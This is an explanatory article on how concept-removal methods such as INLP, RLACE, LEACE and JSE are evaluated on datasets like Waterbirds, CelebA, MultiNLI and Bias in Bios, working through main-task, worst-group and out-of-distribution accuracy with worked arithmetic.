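# How concept-removal methods are evaluated: main-task accuracy, worst-group accuracy and related measures

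## What a spurious concept is and how it is removed from a representation

Concept removal, which many papers call concept erasure, edits a neural network's internal representation so that a classifier stops relying on one feature of its inputs. A concept is anything in the data that people can define and label, such as the background of a photograph, the sex of the person in it, or the word "never" in a sentence. A concept is spurious when it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine that answer. Researchers remove concepts to get classifiers that still work when the correlation no longer holds, and to keep attributes such as gender or race out of decisions. Some also do it to learn which features a network uses.

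The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining bird photographs from one collection with landscapes from another. The main task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background, water or land, is the spurious concept, because they put most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Bird type and background together give four groups. The training correlation holds in the majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and fails in the minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

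Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training set, and the background helps with nearly every picture there. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard classifier that was right on 97.3% of test pictures on average, but on only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. Accuracy in that group is called worst-group accuracy.

A more exact account of "spurious" comes from Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. They write the distribution of the data as a product of three factors:

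p(task label | task features) × p(concept label | concept features) × p(task features, concept features)

In Waterbirds, the bird's pixels determine the bird label, and the surrounding pixels determine the background label. The correlation between the two labels comes entirely from the last factor, which describes which birds appear in front of which landscapes. Photographing waterbirds in forests changes only this factor, so a classifier that uses only the bird keeps its accuracy, while one that uses the background loses accuracy.

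*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, in a simplified linear setting with a spurious correlation of a certain form, the trained classifier puts weight on the concept's features even when the task features alone would allow 100% accuracy. A network that classifies birds might similarly use the background even when the bird is clear.

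### From picture to projection

Repainting the background of every photograph would take a lot of work, and for many concepts nobody knows what to change in the input. Concept-removal methods therefore change the representation instead. A classification network consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called the representation, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into a label. Holstege and colleagues used the image network ResNet-50, which represents each picture with 2,048 numbers, and compressed these to 300 before removing anything. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of representations, and its decision depends only on how far a representation extends along that direction.

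A probe is the same kind of small classifier, trained to predict a different label. If it is trained on the stored vectors to predict water or land, its weights give a direction along which the two backgrounds separate. Linear removal methods assume that a concept occupies a limited set of such directions, a linear subspace. This assumption is called the linear subspace hypothesis, and it is not guaranteed to hold. Holstege and colleagues concede that training may have mixed the bird features with the background features, or dropped one of them, though they cite evidence that networks trained on correlated data tend to learn both. This evidence matters because removing the background can only help if the network has learned something about the bird.

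The procedure then runs as follows. The experimenter trains the network on the main task and freezes it, so that the encoder no longer changes. Next comes a pass over a set of examples with known concept labels, storing the vector for each one. From these vectors and labels a removal method estimates the concept's directions. If the columns of a matrix *V* are perpendicular vectors of length one that span those directions, the edit replaces each representation *z* by

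*z*′ = (*I* − *VV*ᵀ) *z*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The product *V*ᵀ*z* measures how far *z* extends along each concept direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first tracks the bird (positive for waterbirds) and the second tracks the background (positive for water). The final layer adds them and answers "waterbird" when the sum is positive. A landbird on water might have the representation (−2, 3), which sums to 1, so the classifier wrongly answers "waterbird". Projecting out the concept direction, (0, 1), changes the vector to (−2, 0). The sum is now −2, and the classifier correctly answers "landbird". After the projection, the second number is zero for every picture, so later layers can get no information from it.

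The final layer's weights were fitted to the unedited vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) observed that the projection may harm this layer's performance, so they kept the encoder frozen and retrained only the final layer on the edited vectors, which is called refitting. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that refitting a language model typically requires more computation or data than is available, and in those cases the original layer is kept.

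### The two aims of removal

Kumar and colleagues count a removal as successful if it leaves no features that derive from the concept and does not corrupt or remove the features of the main task. They use "derive from" in a causal sense, so a feature derives from the background, for example, if changing the background of a picture would change the feature. Every measure of concept removal tests whether the classifier has stopped using the concept, whether the features needed for the task survive, or both.

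Either aim is easy to meet alone. Replacing every vector with zeros makes the background unusable, and leaving the vectors unchanged preserves the bird perfectly. Meeting both is hard, and researchers disagree about which should take priority. Kumar and colleagues mainly require that removal spare the task features correlated with the concept, and they accept that some trace of the concept may remain in practice. *Null It Out* puts removal first. It aims to affect the end task as little as possible, provided that linear classifiers cannot recover the concept. That priority makes sense for keeping gender out of hiring decisions, but it is harder to defend when the only goal is a bird classifier that works in new places.

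The aims conflict because the spurious concept is correlated with the main-task concept, which is also the reason to remove it. In a training set of cows on grass and penguins on snow, an example from Holstege and colleagues, a probe for grass can use the cow's horns as a cue. The direction it finds then partly encodes horns, so projecting it out also removes some information about them. Researchers can't check for this by inspecting the edited vectors, because realistic datasets have no ground truth about which parts of a representation encode the animal and which encode the background. They have to use indirect tests instead.

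### Five removal methods

Adversarial removal, the oldest of the five methods, acts during training instead of afterwards. A concept classifier learns to predict the concept from the representation, while the encoder learns to support the main task and make that classifier fail. This method is hard to get right. Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Null It Out*, recall earlier experiments in which an attribute seemed protected, but a different classifier with the same architecture could often still extract it. Holstege and colleagues tried many settings on a text dataset and found none that combined high main-task accuracy with concept-classifier accuracy below 55%.

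The other four are post-hoc methods, which take the trained network as given. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear probe for the concept and projects the representations so that the probe's output no longer varies with them. It then trains a new probe on the result and repeats the process until no probe beats guessing the more common concept label. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each encode part of the concept. *Null It Out* used 300 probes for biographies represented by the language model BERT.

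Because INLP runs for so many rounds, it may discard more than necessary. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear regression, INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions to remove. The paper's alternative, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), fixes the number of directions in advance and trains the projection against a probe. Training alternates between updating the probe's weights to lower its prediction error and updating the projection to raise that error. This resembles adversarial removal, except that the encoder stays frozen and only a projection can change the representation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the RLACE objective as a restricted case of a broader scheme for editing several concept and task features together.

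LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs no training loop. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a representation is linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can predict the concept from it better than a constant guess, exactly when every number in the representation has zero covariance with the concept label. For Waterbirds, this means that the pictures with water and the pictures with land have the same average vector. Many linear edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance. Its closed formula rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, projects out whatever covaries with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. Because of the rescaling, the resulting projection is usually oblique rather than perpendicular like the one in the formula above.

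"Least" refers here to distance only. The LEACE formula contains no main-task label, so a small edit may still fall on just those features that distinguish the birds. (SPLICE, which Holstege and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds the requirement that the covariance with the task label stay as it was.)

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), introduced by Holstege and colleagues in 2024, uses the task label as well as the concept label. It jointly fits two linear classifiers, one for the concept and one for the main task, with their directions constrained to be perpendicular, and repeats this to build a subspace for each. A direction counts as part of the concept only if statistical tests show that it predicts the concept better than a majority guess does and better than it predicts the task. JSE then projects out only the concept subspace. The method assumes that the two subspaces are perpendicular,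 or at least that perpendicular parts of them hold most of the information. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the two subspaces overlap in BERT.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in this literature. MultiNLI appears twice in the table because researchers have paired it with two different concepts. The sizes for Waterbirds, CelebA and the first version of MultiNLI come from Sagawa and colleagues.

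| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | sex | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI, negation | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailed, with negation) |
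| MultiNLI, punctuation | contradictory or not | "!!" present or absent | 50,000 | depends on the chosen correlation |
| Bias in Bios | 28 occupations | gender | 258,370 | varies by occupation |

Waterbirds also has 1,199 validation pictures and 5,794 test pictures, and *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the degree of group imbalance differs between the training and test sets. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces.

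MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences often used words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", so Sagawa and colleagues chose negation as the concept. With three task labels, this version has six groups instead of four. Negation may not be truly spurious here, because adding "never" to a sentence can be precisely what makes it contradict another. For this reason, Holstege and colleagues followed earlier work and used two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, which have no bearing on whether it contradicts the first. The punctuation version is the cleaner test because a classifier can ignore "!!" without losing information relevant to the task, while ignoring negation might remove some.

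The experimenter can also set how strongly added punctuation correlates with the label. Holstege and colleagues gained the same control over the image datasets by building new versions. In their training sets, the share of pictures with a given background that show the matching bird ranges from 0.5 (no correlation) to 0.95. Their CelebA training sets have 4,500 pictures, a small fraction of the original. Two papers that report results on "CelebA" may therefore have trained on very different data, and their accuracies may not be comparable.

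*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of the same name, which contains 397,340 short English biographies collected from the web. Each biography begins with a sentence naming the person's occupation, and the classifier predicts that occupation from the rest of the text. The most common occupation is professor, with 118,400 biographies, and the least common is rapper, with 1,406. The concept is gender, inferred from the pronouns; De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label simplifies it. In each occupation, the minority group is whichever gender has fewer biographies.

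The dataset also gives a reason to edit representations and not just inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. For each occupation, they measured the difference between the share of women and the share of men in that occupation whom the classifier labelled correctly. For a classifier that used averaged word vectors, the correlation between this difference and the percentage of women in the occupation was 0.86 before the deletion and 0.71 after it. The remaining words evidently carried a good deal of information about gender.

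## Main-task, worst-group and out-of-distribution accuracy defined

The simplest indirect test is to see how well the edited classifier does its main task. The experimenter runs it on test examples that played no part in training and counts the correct answers. For a classifier *f* and *n* test examples with inputs *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ,

main-task accuracy = (number of examples with *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / *n*

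The same count within one group *g*, for instance landbirds on water, gives that group's accuracy, *a*(*g*). If group *g* makes up a share *w*(*g*) of the test set, the accuracy over the whole set is a weighted average:

average accuracy = Σ *w*(*g*) × *a*(*g*), summed over all groups

The accuracies *a*(*g*) depend on the classifier, but the weights *w*(*g*) depend on whoever put the test set together, so two researchers using different test sets can correctly report different averages for the same classifier.

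### Choosing the weights

If the test data keep the training correlation, each group's weight in the average is its share of the training data. In Waterbirds these shares are about 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues used such weights for their 97.3% average accuracy. Their test set has different proportions because they split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds to get enough pictures of the rare groups, so they measured accuracy on each group separately, then weighted the results.

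Rare groups have little effect on this kind of average. If a classifier went from labelling every waterbird on land correctly to labelling them all wrongly, its average accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard classifier for one pass through the data, its average accuracy was 93.8%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%.

In an uncorrelated test set, the background does not predict the bird, so the minority groups count for much more. Landbirds may still outnumber waterbirds, as long as both types are split between the backgrounds in the same proportions. Another measure averages the accuracies of all groups with equal weight, whatever their size. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, calls this measure adjusted accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,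 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls it average group accuracy.

The results of Holstege and colleagues for LEACE on Waterbirds, at a training correlation of 0.9, show why the weights matter. After the removal, the classifier was right on 61.11% of landbirds on land, 91.14% of landbirds on water, 95.42% of waterbirds on land and 78.57% of waterbirds on water. The plain mean of these four numbers is 81.56%, but the reported average is 78.53%, so the four groups in the test set cannot be equally large. The two landbird groups have a mean of 76.13% and the two waterbird groups a mean of 87.00%. If each bird type is split evenly between the backgrounds and landbirds make up a share *s* of the test set, then

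76.13 *s* + 87.00 (1 − *s*) = 78.53

which gives *s* ≈ 0.78. The standard classifier's accuracies in the same experiment also give 0.78.

Holstege and colleagues say that half of the pictures with each background in this test set show the matching bird. That would make half of all the birds waterbirds, which doesn't fit their accuracies. The accuracies fit the design of Sagawa and colleagues, which splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds and has many more landbirds overall. The CelebA test set of Holstege and colleagues has 500 pictures in each of its four groups. The average reported for it is the plain mean of the four group accuracies, so the paper uses "average" in two senses.

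### Out-of-distribution accuracy

Out-of-distribution accuracy is main-task accuracy on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. For concept removal, the relevant difference is in the correlation. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) specifies test data in which the correlation is "reduced or inverted", adding that some groups may be missing from the training data altogether. As long as the pictures within each group stay of the same kind, only the weights change:

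out-of-distribution accuracy = Σ *w*′(*g*) × *a*(*g*), where *w*′(*g*) is the share of group *g* in the new data

Out-of-distribution accuracy is usually measured on an uncorrelated test set, but the term also covers other test sets. The averages below weight the LEACE accuracies in four ways. Only the 78.5% average comes from Holstege and colleagues; the others are calculated here. The correlated and inverted rows assume 78% landbirds, with 90% of each bird type on its usual background in the correlated row and 10% in the inverted row.

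| Test data | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training correlation kept | 70% | 8% | 2% | 20% | 67.7% |
| Uncorrelated | 39% | 39% | 11% | 11% | 78.5% |
| Equal group weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 81.6% |
| Correlation inverted | 8% | 70% | 20% | 2% | 89.4% |

The same classifier could thus score 68% or 89%, depending on the test set. It scores higher on the inverted test set because it does best on the combinations that were rare in training. A high score on such a test set shows that the classifier no longer follows the training correlation, but it might be either ignoring the background or associating each background with the opposite type of bird. The group accuracies suggest the second explanation here, since on land backgrounds the classifier gets nearly all the waterbirds right and misses 39%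 of the landbirds.

### What losing a shortcut does to each average

Suppose a share *r* of the test pictures have the background that usually goes with the bird. A classifier that stops using the background loses *L* points of accuracy on these pictures and gains *G* points on the others. Its average then changes by

(1 − *r*) *G* − *r* *L*

With *r* = 0.95, as in the original Waterbirds training set, the average rises only if *G* is more than 19 times *L*. With *r* = 0.5, *G* only has to be larger than *L*.

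Successful removal should normally lower average accuracy somewhat on data that keep the correlation, because there the background is evidence about the bird. About 85% of the training pictures with a water background show a waterbird, so "waterbird" is a good guess for a blurred bird on water. On uncorrelated data, the background provides no such evidence and a classifier that relies on it makes avoidable mistakes, so average accuracy can stay the same or rise after removal.

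How much accuracy falls depends on the task features. If the bird alone allowed 100% accuracy, removing the background would not reduce accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved that a classifier may use the concept even then, so a removal that leaves average accuracy unchanged on correlated data has not necessarily failed.

Sagawa and colleagues found the expected tradeoff between average and worst-group accuracy when they tested a training method designed to protect the worst group. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4%, from 63.7% for a standard classifier. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

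### Worst-group accuracy

That training method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), and worst-group accuracy comes from the same line of work. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions) over a set of possible test distributions, rather than the average loss on the training data alone. Earlier versions often included every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, which can optimise a classifier for implausible cases. Sagawa and colleagues instead used prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to define groups by label and concept, and included every mixture of those groups.

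This choice simplifies the problem. The average loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst possible mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss:

highest loss over all mixtures = max over *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

Replacing loss with accuracy turns the maximum into a minimum:

worst-group accuracy = min over *g* of *a*(*g*)

*NeuronTune* (2025) gives the same formula, with the accuracies measured on test data. If a new test set only changes the proportions of these groups, its average accuracy cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy. For example, every average in the LEACE table is above 61.1%.

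Sagawa and colleagues credit the group setting to Hu and colleagues (2018), who studied shifts in how common each label is, and to Oren and colleagues (2019), who studied shifts between sources of text. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations in large neural networks. Yang and colleagues note that papers now mainly report worst-group accuracy as "the gold-standard", and *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a "commonly used proxy metric" for success against spurious features. That paper reports that a standard Waterbirds classifier had an average accuracy of 81.08% but only 34.41% in one minority group.

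The test data must not include examples the classifier was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues' standard classifier labelled every Waterbirds training picture correctly, so even its worst-group accuracy was 100% on those pictures.

A few artificial classifiers help show what each metric measures. The values are the percentages these classifiers would score on Waterbirds.

| Classifier | Average, training weights | Average, uncorrelated test set | Average, equal weights | Worst group |
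|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the bird and never errs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uses only the background | 95 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Always answers "landbird" | 77 | 78 | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When groups are weighted by their share of the training data, a classifier that uses only the background scores 95%. Its uncorrelated average is low, but a classifier that labels every image a landbird gets 78% on that measure, because most of the birds are landbirds. Worst-group accuracy is low for both. However, it also ranks random guessing, which gets about 50% in every group, above some trained networks. The standard classifier of Sagawa and colleagues reached only 41.1% in the worst group of CelebA, with an average of 94.8%. Papers therefore usually report worst-group accuracy together with an average.

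*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which some combinations of label and concept never occur in training. In this model, the error in the worst group depends both on how strongly the classifier relies on the concept and on how well it uses the task features. A removal method can therefore have low worst-group accuracy either because it left background information in place or because it removed the bird features.

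The individual group accuracies provide some of the missing information. In the same model, a classifier that follows the training correlation does worst on combinations absent from the training data, while one that uses the concept in the opposite direction does worst on combinations present in it. The LEACE classifier fits the second pattern, with its lowest accuracy on landbirds on land, the most common combination in the original Waterbirds training set.

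### The minimum is biased downwards

Holstege and colleagues also generated toy data in which each example is a vector of 20 random numbers. The main-task label depends on one of these numbers and the concept label on another. When those two numbers are uncorrelated, all four groups are equally hard to classify. In that setting, a standard classifier averaged between 83.55% and 83.89% accuracy in each group over 100 runs, and about 83.7% overall, but its mean worst-group accuracy was 81.90%.

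The gap arises because the minimum is taken in each run, before averaging. Chance makes a different group come last each time, and the minimum always picks the unluckiest one. In general,

mean of the minimum ≤ minimum of the means

The size of the gap can be predicted from the variation between runs. Holstege and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.17 points for each group's mean accuracy over 100 runs, so a group's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across runs (0.17 × √100). The lowest of four independent, normally distributed values with the same mean and standard deviation is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore 83.7 − 1.03 × 1.7 ≈ 82%, close to the reported value.

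The bias grows with the number of groups. For equally hard groups, the expected minimum is 1.27 standard deviations below the mean with six groups (the number in the negation version of MultiNLI) and 1.42 with eight.

The bias disappears when one group is clearly the worst. For LEACE at correlation 0.9, the reported worst-group accuracy of 61.11% equals the mean accuracy for landbirds on land, so that group must have had the lowest accuracy in all five runs. In the same experiment, JSE left the four groups much closer together, and its reported worst-group accuracy was 87.77%, about one point below its lowest group mean of 88.75%. The bias therefore lowers the score of a method that evens out the groups, so comparisons slightly understate its lead. Averaging each group's accuracy over the runs before taking the minimum would largely avoid this, but the results would not be comparable with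 those of Holstege and colleagues.

Groups can also differ in difficulty without any spurious correlation. In the CelebA experiment with no correlation, the standard classifier's mean accuracy was 92.1% in its best group and 82.7% in its worst, and taking the minimum in each run lowered the latter figure to 81.3%. A gap between average and worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that a classifier uses the concept. The result at zero correlation is a better baseline than a gap of zero.

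### Group size and sampling error

Worst-group accuracy often rests on a small part of the test set. If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is *a* and the test set has *m* examples from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( *a* (1 − *a*) / *m* )

At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points for each landbird group in the Waterbirds test set, which has roughly 2,250 pictures, and 1.6 points for each waterbird group, which has roughly 640. Halving the standard error requires four times as many pictures.

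Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds of their test set for this reason. For the standard classifier with 63.7% worst-group accuracy, the standard deviation of that figure was 1.9 points, compared with 0.2 for average accuracy. If the test set had kept the training proportions, it would have contained about 68 waterbirds on land, and the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy would have been 5.8 points. They could add images of rare groups only because they were making the images themselves. They could not do this for CelebA, where the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 3.7 points.

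Groups become even smaller when a study examines a second concept. Holstege and colleagues tested removal on CelebA with glasses as an additional concept, and their test set contained only 30 blond people with glasses. Each picture therefore accounts for 3.3 points of that group's accuracy, and the standard error in one run is about 8 points when accuracy is near 73%. Over groups defined by hair and glasses, mean worst-group accuracy was 74.2% after removing glasses alone and 69.0% after removing both sex and glasses. The standard errors over five runs were 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the difference is too small to rank the two procedures.

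Papers estimate the uncertainty in accuracy in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues calculate it from the size of the test set, which leaves out the variation from retraining the network. Holstege and colleagues calculate it from the spread between repeated runs, but five runs give only a rough estimate of that spread.

The problem is worse in validation data, which researchers use to choose settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes validation sets with two examples per minority group, so accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

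### What the groups leave out

Computing worst-group accuracy requires a concept label for every test example, even for methods that don't use such labels in training. *NeuronTune* addresses training without these labels, but its evaluation still requires a background label for each test picture. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) likewise uses the lowest accuracy over "pre-defined subgroups" as its primary metric.

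Imprecise labels are less of a problem for training than for evaluation. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO without the label for sex. They used "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four attributes unrelated to the correlation, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups of hair and sex was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct groups and 37.8% for a standard classifier. The substitute labels worked fairly well for training, but Sagawa and colleagues still needed the correct labels to measure this accuracy.

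Worst-group accuracy cannot show whether a classifier depends on a concept that nobody has labelled. In the glasses experiment, after JSE had removed only sex, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% over the groups of hair and sex, but 71.8% over the groups of hair and glasses. Part of that difference is noise and bias from the group of 30, but a researcher with labels only for sex would have reported the 80.0% and had no reason to look further.

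Worst-group accuracy also misses differences within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds. The group's name and labels stay the same, but most of the methods compared have notably lower worst-group accuracy afterwards. One of them, PDE, had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, and its performance fell by about 34.7%. Accuracy on a mixture of the groups is therefore guaranteed to be at least as high as worst-group accuracy only while each group contains the same kind of examples as in the test. Labels in a standard benchmark can also be wrong, and the paper repeats its Waterbirds comparison with corrected ones.

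Raising worst-group accuracy can also worsen a classifier's results on other measures, such as worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, for example the share of the people it calls blond who are blond. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found this tradeoff, which they call "fundamental".

A made-up example shows how worst-group accuracy and precision can conflict. A classifier is tested on 100 blond men and 4,900 dark-haired men. It correctly labels 50 of the blond men and wrongly labels 49 of the dark-haired men as blond. Its accuracy is 50% in the blond group and 99% in the dark-haired group, and its precision is 50 out of 99, or 51%. If it is then adjusted to answer "blond" more often, so that its accuracy is 90% in both groups, it correctly labels 90 blond men but also labels 490 dark-haired men as blond. Worst-group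 accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, while precision falls to 90 out of 580, or 16%. This may not matter much for hair colour, but in a medical test it would mean that most people with a positive result were healthy.

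## Why a method that lowers both accuracies has not succeeded

In the Waterbirds experiments of Holstege and colleagues, at a training correlation of 0.9, four of the five removal methods left the classifier with lower average accuracy and lower worst-group accuracy than before. One could defend such a result as the price of giving up useful information. On an uncorrelated test set that defence fails, given three premises:

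1. A removal succeeds if the classifier stops using the concept and the features it needs for the main task survive.
2. On an uncorrelated test set the concept does not help with the main task, so a classifier that drops it and keeps its task features should be at least as accurate on average as before.
3. The standard classifier does worst in a group where the concept points to the wrong answer, so worst-group accuracy should rise once the classifier stops using the concept.

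If all three hold, a successful removal lowers neither accuracy. A method that lowers both must have destroyed task features, made the classifier rely on the concept in a new way, or both. Conversely, Holstege and colleagues take good accuracy on uncorrelated data as an indication that the concept is gone and the task features are intact.

Strictly, a fall in either accuracy would contradict the premises, but a fall in only one can have a harmless explanation. Worst-group accuracy is measured on few examples, so it can fall by chance, and some users will accept lower average accuracy in exchange for higher worst-group accuracy. When both clearly fall, users lose average accuracy without that gain.

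### Why average accuracy should hold up

On an uncorrelated test set, the background gives no information about the bird, so a standard classifier should become more accurate when it stops using the background. On correlated test data, average accuracy normally falls. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained a small network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version of the network also received a label for whether the person wore earrings, the spurious feature. Removing that label lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%, but raised accuracy in the worst group, people with earrings but no lipstick, from 33.3% to 59.1%.

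That group made up only 3.4% of the test set, while people with neither earrings nor lipstick made up 52.0%. If all four groups counted equally, so that earrings and lipstick were uncorrelated, the average would rise from 73.3% to 77.6%. The reported loss of one point thus comes from the test set's group proportions. Anyone applying the argument to a published average has to check these proportions first.

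A harder objection is that the concept may carry real information about the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish two kinds of spurious feature. The probability of necessity is the probability that an example's label would change if the feature took a different value. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature to an example that has neither the feature nor a given label would produce that label. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient.

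By this definition, a feature can be spurious and still necessary. In a film review, replacing "Titanic" with another title does not change the sentiment, so the title is irrelevant. The word "not" alone does not make a review negative, but deleting it can reverse the meaning, so a good classifier has to use it together with the words around it.

Balancing the test set does not remove this problem, as one of their artificial tasks shows. Each input is a sequence of ten integers, and the label is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the first two integers are identical, or the number 2 appears in the sequence. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Knowing only whether a 2 appears then does not help predict the label, so the two are uncorrelated in the usual sense. Yet a classifier that cannot detect the 2 can only guess. For such a concept, the second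 premise is false, and a fall in both accuracies would show only that the concept was the wrong thing to remove.

Joshi and colleagues also tested removal on real text. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI data in which label and feature were independent, then applied INLP and measured accuracy in the minority group. One feature was lexical overlap, where the second sentence mostly repeats words from the first. Overlap matters for entailment because if a shared word is replaced with an unrelated one, the first sentence usually no longer entails the second. After about 300 rounds of INLP, a probe could no longer predict overlap well, and task accuracy dropped sharply. When they removed the "!!" punctuation feature instead, task accuracy did not change significantly.

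The objection is therefore strong for overlap and for negation words, but much weaker for the three datasets that Holstege and colleagues used. In MultiNLI, their concept is "!!". In Waterbirds, the backgrounds come from unrelated photographs. In CelebA, sex predicts hair colour well, but the hair itself is visible in the picture.

Even an irrelevant concept can be costly to remove. Earlier work had found two reasons, which Khani and Liang recount: the task features may be too noisy to do the job alone, or the removal may corrupt them. They add a third, which comes from how training chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well. Their example has two task features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, with

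target *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and spurious feature *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂

The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. It contains no information about the effect of *z*₂. Among all the weights that fit it, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Without *s*, the result is a weight of 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂, with a sum of squares of 4. With *s*, training can put a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, for a sum of only 2. The prediction is then

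*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂

If α is 1.5, the weight on *z*₂ is nearly right, and removing *s* changes it to zero. If α is −3, removing *s* helps. In both cases, *s* contains no information that *z*₁ and *z*₂ lack, and removing it leaves both of them unchanged.

Khani and Liang proved a general version for linear regression without noise. Unless the target is a multiple of the spurious feature, the values of the target and the spurious feature in the training and test data do not determine whether removal helps, because one can always construct task features for which removal lowers the error and others for which it raises the error. This is true even for balanced data, so the second premise can be expected to hold but is not guaranteed.

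The proof applies only when there are fewer training examples than features. Holstege and colleagues compressed their representations to at most 300 features and had far more training examples than that for CelebA and MultiNLI, so their final layers did not meet this condition. In Khani and Liang's experiments with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between the networks with and without the spurious feature also shrank as the training set grew.

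On CelebA, most of the lost average accuracy could be recovered without giving the network the earrings label again. A network with that label was used to annotate 50,000 more photographs, and a second network was trained on these annotations without the label. The second network reached 83.2% average accuracy and 58.7% accuracy in the formerly worst group. Most of the original loss in average accuracy therefore did not come from losing information about lipstick.

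When a dataset contains several spurious concepts, a fall in both accuracies may also come from one that nobody removed. In another experiment, they gave the network two spurious labels, hair colour and earrings, and then removed hair colour. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%, and accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The network no longer received the hair colour label, but it had come to depend more on earrings. This is not quite a counterexample to the argument, because the test data were correlated and the groups divide people by earrings, not hair colour.

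### Why the worst group should gain

The third premise also needs a condition. A standard classifier is less accurate on landbirds on water because the background suggests a waterbird, so removing the background concept should raise accuracy in that group. But worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, so it can still fall if accuracy in another group drops below the old minimum.

Suppose landbirds on land were so well camouflaged that a classifier using only the bird would recognise just 60% of them. A standard classifier, which also uses the background, might recognise 90% of them but only 80% of landbirds on water. After a perfect removal of the background concept, accuracy might be 60% on land and 95% on water. If the two groups are equally large, average accuracy falls from 85% to 77.5% and worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, even though the removal worked as intended.

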